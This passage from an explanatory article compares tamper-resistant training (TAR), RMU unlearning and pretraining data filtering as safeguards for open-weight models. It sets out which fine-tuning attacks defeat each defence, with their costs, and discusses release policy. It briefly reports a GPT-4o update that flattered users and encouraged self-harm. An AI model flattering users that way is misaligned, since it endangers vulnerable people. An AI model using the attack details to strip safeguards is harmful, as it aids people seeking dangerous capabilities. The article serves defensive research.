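It also explains why the original attacks had been so consistent. A bug in the software that loads the training text had replaced the team's chosen seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their text in orders already used in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, Tamirisa's team repeated one attack five times and confirmed that the results varied at 1,000 steps, though all five runs still showed consistent resistance for the first 500. In the abstract, the team changed its claim of resistance from "thousands of steps" to "hundreds".

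The revised tests use 26 biology attacks of 500 steps each, with three seeds per attack. TAR's average score after an attack is 35.2%, up from 31.3% in the original paper. TAR is clearly harder to undo than RMU with these attacks, which recovered 17% of the accuracy TAR had removed [(35.2 − 28.1) / (70.5 − 28.1)], compared with 86% for RMU. According to the revision, TAR's resistance to LoRA is uneven, and attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, so developers should treat it as a supplement to other protections.

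The 26 attacks do not include the gentler one from Qi's team, so the revised average doesn't address the most damaging criticism. Three of them start gradually, but over far fewer steps, and two use retain-set text but start at full strength. Qi's team ran its attacks for 1,000 steps, but the developers now claim resistance for only 500, so whether the gentler attack would succeed within that limit remains in dispute.

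The answer may not matter much to a determined attacker, since another 500 steps take very little compute. Tamirisa's team found that simulating longer attacks during training made the resistance last longer, so a developer with more computing power might raise the limit. Some later defences have also outlasted TAR. But longer training of the same kind would not necessarily stop LoRA or a gradual start, because those attacks differ from the simulated ones in method as well as length.

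## What does the dispute mean for models that anyone can download?

A developer who releases a model's weights should expect someone to remove the safeguards in them. Keeping hazardous text out of the original training data has held up longer than adding a safeguard afterwards. But most of the evidence comes from small models, and filtering has worked less well than hoped in some larger ones. Researchers still disagree about whether an imperfect safeguard is worth having, and whether it should count in favour of releasing a model.

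### Why a release is hard to undo

In a talk on TAR in October 2024, Mazeika presented open weights as a dilemma. He said they spread the benefits of AI, make power less concentrated and speed up academic research. He thought that much of the work to defend language models against hostile prompts would have been impossible without Meta's open Llama models. But a developer who puts a model on the internet also gives it to terrorist groups. Llama 2's safeguards resisted hostile prompts well, he said, yet people had removed them by fine-tuning within about a week of its release.

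TAR was meant to reduce that risk while keeping the benefits, including ordinary fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a protected model on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two. However, a user whose data happened to contain hazardous biology could end up with a damaged model. The team also gave developers a legal reason to protect their models, since a company that makes its model easy to adapt for serious harm may be liable for negligence. But they see tamper resistance only as a supplement to other protections, because nobody can "unrelease" a model once its safeguard fails.

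A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, put filters around it and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off separate filters, so only the protections inside the weights remain, and fine-tuning can undo those. Dan Hendrycks and another of Mazeika's colleagues at the Center for AI Safety helped write the paper.

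Open models now follow closed ones quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. He counted only public models, so the gap to the labs' private models may be wider. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

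By any of these figures, if a closed model has a worrying ability, an open model will probably match it within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an example from October 2026, in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### Leaving the knowledge out

RMU and TAR are both applied to models that have already learned hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the material rather than recover suppressed knowledge.

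They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. To build the filter, they used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The stricter version removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final phase. In a looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

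The team also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The flaw also affects the RMU results, because some of the accuracy that attackers restored may have been skill at multiple-choice tests, though not all of it, since the best restored scores were above 60%.

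On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the forget set itself, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the team's versions of circuit breakers did. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not affect the filtered models. The team left out TAR because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate, so there is no direct comparison between TAR and filtering.

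They found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and non-biological knowledge. But these were basic models without chat training, and dropping one document in twelve could have effects that such tests miss. The experiment also favoured the filter, because the filter's key terms came from the same papers as the test questions. A developer who has to guess which texts are dangerous cannot choose key terms as precisely.

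A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. To test this, the team used another model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then supplied each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers largely prevented such answers, because they disrupt the model's processing of the topic even when the information is in the prompt.

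| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Resists partly | Resist better | Resist |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fail much sooner | Resist about as well as filtering |
| Hazardous passage in the prompt | Fails | Resist | Resist |
| Fine-tuning plus a hazardous passage | Fails | Fail | Fail |

The last row may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. Experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a model that lacks knowledge of biology would help an attacker less than one that has it, even when both can search the web.

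### Mixed results from other models

Mazeika's own later work on filtering is less encouraging. He is the last author of *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), whose first author, Boyi Wei, had worked with Qi on the critique of TAR. Wei and colleagues tested Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases, and simple probes found signs of it even without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues warn against making filtering the only defence, and note that they tested just one model.

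OpenAI was also disappointed by filtering. It had reduced the amount of biology-related text in the training data for gpt-oss, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Developers often don't publish how much text they remove, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a filter removed too little or whether filtering works less well on more capable models. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to help with crime. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

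Nobody yet knows how well filtering works in the largest models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models may also learn more from any hazardous text the filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how hard it is to restore the missing ability in protein models of different sizes. *DETER* (2026) explores using the hazardous text during the original training, instead of discarding it, to make the subject harder to learn later.

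### Is a higher cost worth having?

Supporters of imperfect safeguards can point out that attackers differ in skill and patience, and that some will give up. But computing costs alone will stop very few. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

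O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good text on the missing subject. Based on WMDP's budget of more than $200,000, they estimate that this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. This is the best argument for filtering, because someone who wants a model's help for lack of expertise would struggle to choose the texts an expert would. The estimate may be too high, however, since the WMDP money also paid experts to write thousands of questions, and the biology forget set consists of existing scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent collecting such texts affects an attack's success.

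A more basic objection is that a safeguard only has to be removed once. Whoever removes it can publish the altered model for anyone to download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. The relevant test is therefore how hard the safeguard is to remove for the most capable person willing to share the result. Filtering may do better on this test if the people able to teach a model about biological weapons are less inclined to publish that model, but that is a guess about their motives.

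In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection current safeguards give. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying up to 40 variations of each, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including the one with circuit breakers, could be made to score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without a defence, but it scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

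Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps of training on mostly harmless text. Adjusting TAR's settings lowered one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. Neither TAR nor the other defence they adjusted kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. Tamper-resistant training may therefore stop accidental damage and weak attacks. They tested models' refusals and did not test data filtering.

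### Should safeguards count towards a decision to release?

The argument against counting the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model is that a release is permanent. If someone invents a better attack a year later, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. On this view, a developer should release a model only if what it could do without any safeguards would be acceptable.

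OpenAI took roughly this approach with gpt-oss. It delayed the release and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. It then ran biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The altered versions scored about the same on average as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open model with access to web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available, and released it.

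Transformer objects that this standard shifts with each open release, because each one raises the level that the next developer can match. A series of releases that each add little risk could therefore add a lot together. A fixed limit on an altered model's capabilities would avoid this, but developers would first have to agree on one.

The opposite objection is that developers would have little reason to build lasting safeguards if release decisions never took them into account. A filtered model that still lacked the filtered knowledge after a serious attempt to retrain it would be less dangerous than an unfiltered one, and the decision to release it should reflect that. A sensible compromise is to credit a safeguard only for the protection that remains after a strong attack. By that standard, RMU would get almost no credit and TAR little more, while filtering would get some if the developer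 had tested it on the model in question.

Refusing to release a model also has drawbacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models for which there is no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on phones without a signal. Neither example needs one of the most capable models, so they are a better argument against a general ban than against caution in releasing those models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in mid-2026 and decided against it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, though it warns that current rules are inadequate for the risks.

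### What developers can do before release

Casper and colleagues recommend working on measures taken before the weights are public, including data filtering, tampering tests and staged release. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their support for filtering is not independent evidence that it works.

In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group, or keeps part of the model on its own servers, and watches how people use it. An attacker can wait for the full release, but staging gives the developer a chance to find problems and cancel that release. Keeping part of the model private makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

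Tampering tests are useful even for closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with that of prompt attacks the testers had held back, so a tampering test can help reveal undiscovered weaknesses. But such tests can only show that a model is at least as dangerous as the best attack tried makes it. TAR looked strong against the attacks its developers chose, which is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests. TamperBench, a public toolkit, would make this easier.

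In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. According to Transformer, developers make release decisions using their own judgement, without shared standards. Any requirement to run tampering tests would have to specify how much fine-tuning the attacker can do, because a model protected by TAR might pass at 500 steps and fail at 1,000. It would also need to cover a range of attacks, or developers could train their models to withstand only the attack used in the test.

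Some researchers would put more effort into controls outside the model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues for controlling the physical steps towards a biological weapon, such as DNA synthesis and access to specialised equipment, because those controls depend much less on how capable or open models become. Such controls would do little to prevent computer intrusion, which requires no laboratory.
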